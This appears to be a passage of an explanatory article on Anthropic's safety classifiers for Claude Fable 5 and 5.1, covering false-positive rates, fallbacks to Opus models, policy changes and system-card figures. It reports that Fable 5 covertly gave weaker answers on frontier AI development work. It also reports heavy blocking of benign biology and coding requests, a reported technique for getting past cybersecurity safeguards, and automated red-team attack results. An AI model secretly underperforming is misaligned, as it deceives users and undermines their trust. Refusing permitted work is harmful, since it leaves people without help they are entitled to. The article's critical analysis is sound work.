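- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems, much of which they block as part of the safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging and incident response, which they are not meant to block.

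Under this policy, the fallbacks on Lee's incident-response work were false positives. They are consistent with the result of 0 out of 15 on computer security questions, because Anthropic had weighted the classifier's training data towards long tasks by AI agents, which are very different from exam questions.

The policy also shows why anyone publishing a false-positive rate needs to say whether blocks on low-risk dual-use requests count as errors. If they do, the rate includes requests that Anthropic knowingly chose to block. If they don't, widening the margin in that tier would leave the rate unchanged even though users would encounter more blocks.

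Critics were angriest that Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on developing frontier AI models. Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who called the practice "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called it "secret sabotage". The visible cybersecurity and biology filters, by contrast, come across as frustrating but defensible in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

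Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with visible fallbacks. In a statement reposted by Willison (2026), the company said it had been able to target hidden safeguards narrowly, with very few false positives, whereas visible ones have to withstand people probing them. An attacker who sees every block can keep adjusting the request, so a visible classifier may need a wider safety margin. However, users can't report false positives they never see, so outsiders had no good way to check the company's claim that there were few.

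### Blocking one reported technique

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on June 12, when the US government imposed export controls on it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Before restoring access on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

This figure covers only target requests. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, how much they varied or the old classifier's block rate on the same attempts. It also doesn't report how the retraining affected misses on other harmful requests, which could have risen or fallen.

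The announcement acknowledges that the new classifier flagged benign coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't say by how much. Most coding requests are benign, so even a small rise in the rate of false flags would have affected many more people than the technique did.

Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker public models could also do. If so, the retraining prevented little direct harm relative to the false alarms it added. But export controls were keeping the model offline when the company made the change, so it had to consider more than the balance between the two error rates.

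### Fewer fallbacks and fewer false alarms

For the August update, Anthropic's staff rewrote the biology rules to exempt specific benign uses, consulted experts, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

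Fallbacks include correct flags, so an 85% drop in fallbacks can differ from the drop in the false-positive rate. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them on requests that the new rules still cover, and the new version produces 150. If the new version still flags all 100 covered requests, false alarms have fallen from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If it flags none of them, false alarms have fallen to 150, or by 83%. In this example, the drop in fallbacks is close to the drop in false alarms either way, but it doesn't show whether the classifier still catches any of the requests it should.

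An 85% drop in fallbacks without new misses is possible only if at most 15% of the original fallbacks were correct. For example, if 300 of the 1,000 original fallbacks were on requests that the new rules still cover, a version with only 150 fallbacks must miss at least 150 of those requests. Given how broadly Fable 5 blocked biology at launch, the share of correct fallbacks may well have been 15% or less, but professional biologists also send many of the dual-use requests that Anthropic still wants to block.

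In the bell-curve model, either a threshold change or a more sensitive classifier can produce the same drop in false positives. Moving the threshold from −2 back to 0 cuts the false-positive rate from 16% to 2.3%, a fall of about 86%, but raises the miss rate from 0.6% to 6.7%. Raising sensitivity (d′) from 3.5 to 4.5 would make the same cut while still missing only 0.6% of violations.

Anthropic describes both kinds of change in its announcement. A diagram shows the boundary moving to let more requests through, and the company writes that the classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Anthropic also checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology. A classifier with either of the miss rates in the example would fit that description.

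Some fallbacks also disappeared because the rules changed. Flagging the giraffe question was correct under the June rules but would be a mistake under the August rules. Users benefit from fewer fallbacks whatever the cause, but the drop doesn't show that the classifier follows its rules more accurately.

Fallbacks on live traffic can decline without any change to the classifier if biologists give up on the model. Replaying recorded requests avoids this problem.

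### A narrower cybersecurity policy

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, whose classifiers now let any user search for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block these searches in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. Anthropic attributes this partly to allowing the source code searches, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

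The more of the old blocks the new policy made unnecessary, the less of the 60% reduction reflects better classification. Suppose that, judged by the new policy, the old version wrongly blocked 1,000 requests, and 400 of them were newly permitted searches for vulnerabilities in source code. If the new version allows all 400, it needs to eliminate only 200 of the other 600 false alarms to reach a 60% reduction. False alarms on requests that the policy change didn't affect would then have fallen by a third.

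The 60% reduction also depends on its baseline, which the two news reports don't specify. Anthropic's retraining in June had increased false alarms on routine coding, so if the baseline is that version, some of the reduction could just be a return to the launch rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 does compare the new safeguards with Fable 5 at launch, and predicts "significantly fewer false positives".

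The system card describes tests that separate these effects better than the headline figure does. In one, Anthropic took cybersecurity traffic from two Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's, a model with weaker hacking skills. Because the sessions are benign, a lower block rate means fewer false positives, provided the language model sorted them correctly. Opus users may also do different work from Fable users, so the result may not hold for Fable traffic.

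Another test covers both sides of the rule change, with searches for vulnerabilities in source code as the targets and searches in compiled programs as the controls. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the targets than Fable 5 did. But Anthropic collected these requests with monitoring probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, and the first stage of the Fable classifiers is also such a probe. If the monitoring probes and this first stage miss the same requests, the test set doesn't include them.

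### The same flag in different products

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, when a request is flagged, the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switch to Opus and notify the user. The API, which developers use to build their own products, blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers who want a fallback have to turn it on or write their own.

This difference complicated outside tests of Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators using the API got refusals instead of answers, while those using Claude Code got some answers from Opus 4.8 and had to search separate logs to identify them. The MMLU test ran Claude Code from a script and got an error message for each blocked question. Its author warns that one such error can halt a whole group of cooperating agents.

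Products also receive different kinds of requests. Someone who asks a chat app about lab results would have noticed the August update, but a programmer probably wouldn't have. The June retraining and the September release mostly affected coding. The 85% figure covers all of Anthropic's products together, so the change in any one product could have been larger or smaller.

The chance that a session is flagged also depends on how many requests it contains. If each request independently has a 0.25% chance of being flagged, a chat session with 20 requests has a 5% chance of at least one flag, and an agent session with 200 has a 39% chance. Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users. If 4% of sessions involved biology and every one of them fell back, the average could still be under 5%, even though biologists couldn't use the model for biology.

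A false alarm's effect on users can change even when false alarms are equally frequent. At launch, requests flagged for biology fell back to Opus 4.8, and by August they fell back to the more capable Opus 5. The effect also depends on the category. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it when the reason is biology, distillation (copying the model's abilities) or frontier AI development, but not when it is cybersecurity. Anthropic's stated reason is that the three charged categories had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't give the rates. Biology is one of the three, although it drew many complaints in June. A low false-positive rate is easier to achieve there because the policy still covers virology and toxicology, so flagging requests on those topics can count as correct.

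### Error rates in system cards

Several figures in system cards, the long safety reports that accompany new models, look like classifier error rates but aren't. For example, Fable 5 refused 0.49% of benign prompts on sensitive topics in the Claude.ai app with its classifiers active. If a classifier flags a prompt and Opus answers it, the user doesn't get a refusal, so the classifiers could flag many benign prompts without raising this figure.

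The corresponding figure for Fable 5.1 was 0.34%, but Anthropic ran that test without the classifiers. It had also updated the test prompts, and the later card lists a rate of 0.59% for Fable 5. The 0.49% and 0.34% figures are therefore not directly comparable.

The 407 out of 410 figure comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. It implies a miss rate of 0.7% per run, but the classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag a run. The miss rate per request would be much higher if the earlier turns also counted as violations. The card describes no attempt to disguise the runs' purpose.

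For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of recall on harmful cybersecurity examples, meaning that they reached the top score. This is the closest result to a published miss rate for any of the four changes. But developers can't use a saturated test to tell whether the next version is better, and the test may not include the kinds of request that the classifiers miss.

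Tests with attackers fill part of this gap. For the June card, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. For the September card, the security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones, though with a sample of 100, its true success rate on harmful questions could still be as high as about 3%. These results reflect both the classifiers and the model's own tendency to refuse, so they don't isolate the effect of a classifier change.

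Developers of downloadable guard models have published more directly comparable figures. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 gives recall and false-positive rate, and the change in each from Llama Guard 3. OpenAI's exact-agreement figure for gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Both companies tested on labelled datasets, so neither measured error rates on a live product's traffic.
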